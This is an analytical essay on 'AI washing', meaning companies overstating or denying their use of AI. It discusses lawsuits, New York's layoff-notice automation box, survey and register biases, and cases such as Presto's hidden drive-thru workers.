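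The number of AI-related cases is a poor measure of how many firms claim AI they do not have. Quinn Emanuel cites seven AI-related private class actions by investors in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. More companies talked about AI in those years, so the number of lawsuits could have doubled even if the share of false claims stayed the same.

### Looking for AI washing outside the courts

An early attempt to measure the problem more widely was a 2019 review of 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies, by the London investment firm MMC Ventures. In about 40% of cases, it found no evidence that AI was important to what the firm sold. Third parties, such as the operators of business databases, had often applied the label, and the review did not establish how many of the firms had used it themselves. News reports nevertheless treated the finding as proof that start-ups were faking AI.

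To avoid this problem, a researcher can compare a company's statements in annual reports or on its website with its AI patents, the specialists it hires or the products it sells. A company that talks constantly about AI but has no AI patents or data scientists looks suspicious.

The Nate and Presto cases show how checking a firm's AI claims against its hiring or patents could go wrong. Nate had bought AI technology and hired a team of data scientists, so it would probably have passed a hiring check, even though its automation rate was allegedly close to zero. Patents would have been a better guide to Presto, which an asset manager criticised in 2022 for having none. But a patent check would also cast doubt on an honest firm that licenses a chatbot from a large AI company, since the firm needs neither patents nor specialists to use it.

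Even a fairly good test for false AI claims would flag many honest companies. Suppose 1,000 companies say they use AI and 100 of those claims are false. A test that flags 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones would flag 80 + 180 = 260 companies, of which only 31% had made a false claim. A regulator could use such a test to choose which companies to examine, but the 260 would be a poor estimate of how common AI washing is.

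A narrow definition of AI can also lead a researcher to record a firm's truthful claim to use AI as AI washing. For example, a search for "deep learning" in job adverts would find nothing at a lender that relies on gradient boosting.

### Denying that a product is AI

Investors can lose money when a firm falsely claims to use AI, and they may then have a reason to sue and documents to show a court. If a firm falsely denies using AI, the only trace is usually a missing register entry or audit, and the people affected, such as rejected applicants, may never learn that the software existed. Regulators would therefore find fewer false denials than false claims of AI use, even if both were equally common.

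Much of the argument that firms widely deny using AI is based on their incentives to do so. Banks lobbied openly over logistic regression in the EU, but that is different from misdescribing a product. Employers that said New York City's hiring law did not cover them may have been right. The warning about regressions disguised as fixed rules identifies a loophole, but no firm is known to have used it.

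Companies' statements about layoffs come closer to showing that firms describe AI differently to different audiences, although they concern AI's effects, not whether a product contains it. In early 2024, UPS's chief executive said that new technology, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. Machine learning, for example, let salespeople prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs. Fortune (2024) calls this an "AI two-step", in which companies advertise efficiency to investors and play down job losses to everyone else.

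The UPS example is an anecdote, and the two statements may not conflict, since a tool can make a job unnecessary without being the reason for a particular dismissal. HubSpot, a software company, said something similar when it announced about 660 layoffs. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes HubSpot's chief executive as saying that AI efficiencies had not driven the cuts, but that the company's new AI strategy required it to move faster.

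### New York's empty box

In March 2025, New York State began asking employers about automation in the notices they must file before mass layoffs. Employers tick a box on the form if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and those that tick it must name the technology. Two months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had pointed out that employers might be reluctant to admit the cause.

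No employer ticked the box in the first year. By shortly before the anniversary, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) confirmed in May that none had ticked the box. In early December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices with the box ticked, though apparently based on the first year.

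If each of the 162 employers had a 2% chance of ticking the box, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so is:

0.98^162 = 4%

Probably fewer than about 2% of employers were willing to tick it. The calculation cannot separate employers that had nothing to report from those that had something to report but didn't.

A narrow definition of AI cannot explain the result. The box covers any kind of automation, so it should include a self-service till, a gradient-boosted model or even a hand-written rule, if it helped to eliminate jobs. An employer gains nothing by arguing that its software is only statistics. The word "contributed" is less clear, and National Law Review suggests that some employers may wonder whether it means one cause among several or the only cause. They may also doubt that they have to answer, because the state changed the form but not the law behind it.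 Gutstein and Uddin (2025), however, describe the box as mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*.

Another reason is that many job losses are never reported on the form. An employer generally has to report a mass layoff only if it affects at least 250 full-time workers, or at least 25 who make up at least a third of the site's staff. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a nurses' union blamed AI for the loss of 12 nursing jobs at a Bronx hospital. Even if the union is right, 12 jobs are too few to count as a mass layoff. A firm that leaves posts empty when people resign has no layoffs to report.

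Yet American employers do cite AI when they announce job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributes 54,694 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025 and 142,393, or 21% of the total, in the same months of 2026, according to Giella. Those figures cover the whole country and include announced plans, so they do not show that any New York employer filed a false notice. They may also overstate AI's role, since investors may rather hear about automation than weak sales.

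The best test would compare what an employer told investors about a layoff with what it told the state about the same layoff. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as companies that left the box empty despite having discussed adopting AI. This evidence doesn't meet that test, because a company can adopt AI in one department and close another for unrelated reasons.

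California employers will soon face a similar question. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that a law signed on September 30, 2026, and effective in July 2027, requires extra disclosure when AI "or other automated technology" causes a mass layoff, but leaves the penalties unchanged. Employers will have less reason to think the disclosure is optional because the law itself requires it, but they will still decide for themselves what caused the layoff.

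### Opposite errors in surveys and registers

Take 100 firms, of which 20 use AI under an agreed definition. Suppose five of the others would exaggerate if they had something to gain, and four of the 20 would deny using AI if admitting it brought duties:

| Where the firms answer | Firms recorded as using AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone answers truthfully | 20 |
| A survey that rewards a modern image | 25 |
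| A register that brings duties | 16 |
| A survey in which both errors occur | 21 |

The survey and the register differ by nine firms even though the definition and the software are the same. In the last row the total is almost right, but nine of the 100 answers are wrong. Those errors would matter to anyone using the survey to study which firms adopt AI.

Firms probably do little deliberate exaggerating in official surveys, because statistical offices keep individual answers confidential, even from investors. Vendors' labels can still affect the results through their customers. If an accounting-software company starts to describe an old hand-written rule as AI, thousands of small businesses may report in good faith that they use AI. If 3% of firms use that software and nothing else they consider AI, the measured adoption rate could rise by up to three percentage points without any change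 in technology. The US Census Bureau's new example of "AI-powered forecasting or pricing" may make this more likely, since a small firm often relies on the vendor to tell it whether its forecasts use AI.

Exaggeration about real AI has a different effect. A restaurant with Presto's system could truthfully answer yes to a survey question about whether it used speech recognition, but the hidden workers would distort its answers about how many orders AI handled or how many jobs it had replaced.

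Firms have more reason to deny using AI when admitting it would put them on a register, since an entry can bring paperwork and criticism but rarely new customers. Studies that identify AI start-ups from the companies' own websites are more likely to pick up exaggerated claims, because those websites are advertisements.

### How to catch a misleading label

Comparing a firm's statements is the easiest way to check them. In August 2023, Presto said its system took over 95% of orders without human intervention, but it disclosed in a November filing that people had to help with more than 70%. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* compares the two figures. The November filing was also incomplete, because Presto later disclosed that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that people handled every order at most of the others. Presto made these disclosures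 only after learning that the SEC was investigating. Comparing statements doesn't work if a firm makes the same false claim to every audience.

An inspector can establish more with the right records. For Presto, a log showing who entered each of 100 random orders would have been enough. Test purchases would have been less reliable for Nate, because Saniger allegedly prioritized investors' orders to make them go smoothly. He also allegedly restricted access to a dashboard that showed the true automation rate. An inspector could open the lender's credit-scoring model and confirm within minutes that it is a logistic regression, but would still need a legal ruling on whether that is AI.

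More specific questions would also make it harder for firms to give a convenient answer. A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2026 would require larger employers to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many posts they had left unfilled because of it. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). An employer could still enter zero for every figure, but a false number is easier to check against payroll records than an empty box.

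Lawmakers can also remove the reason to argue about the label by basing legal duties on how a decision is made. California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply to any computation that replaces human judgement, so the lender would gain nothing under them by calling its software statistics. It would, however, gain by exaggerating its staff's role. Presto hid its workers to make its product look automated. A lender under these rules has a reason to do the opposite and put a reviewer's name on every decision, including those the reviewer never examined. To detect that, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.
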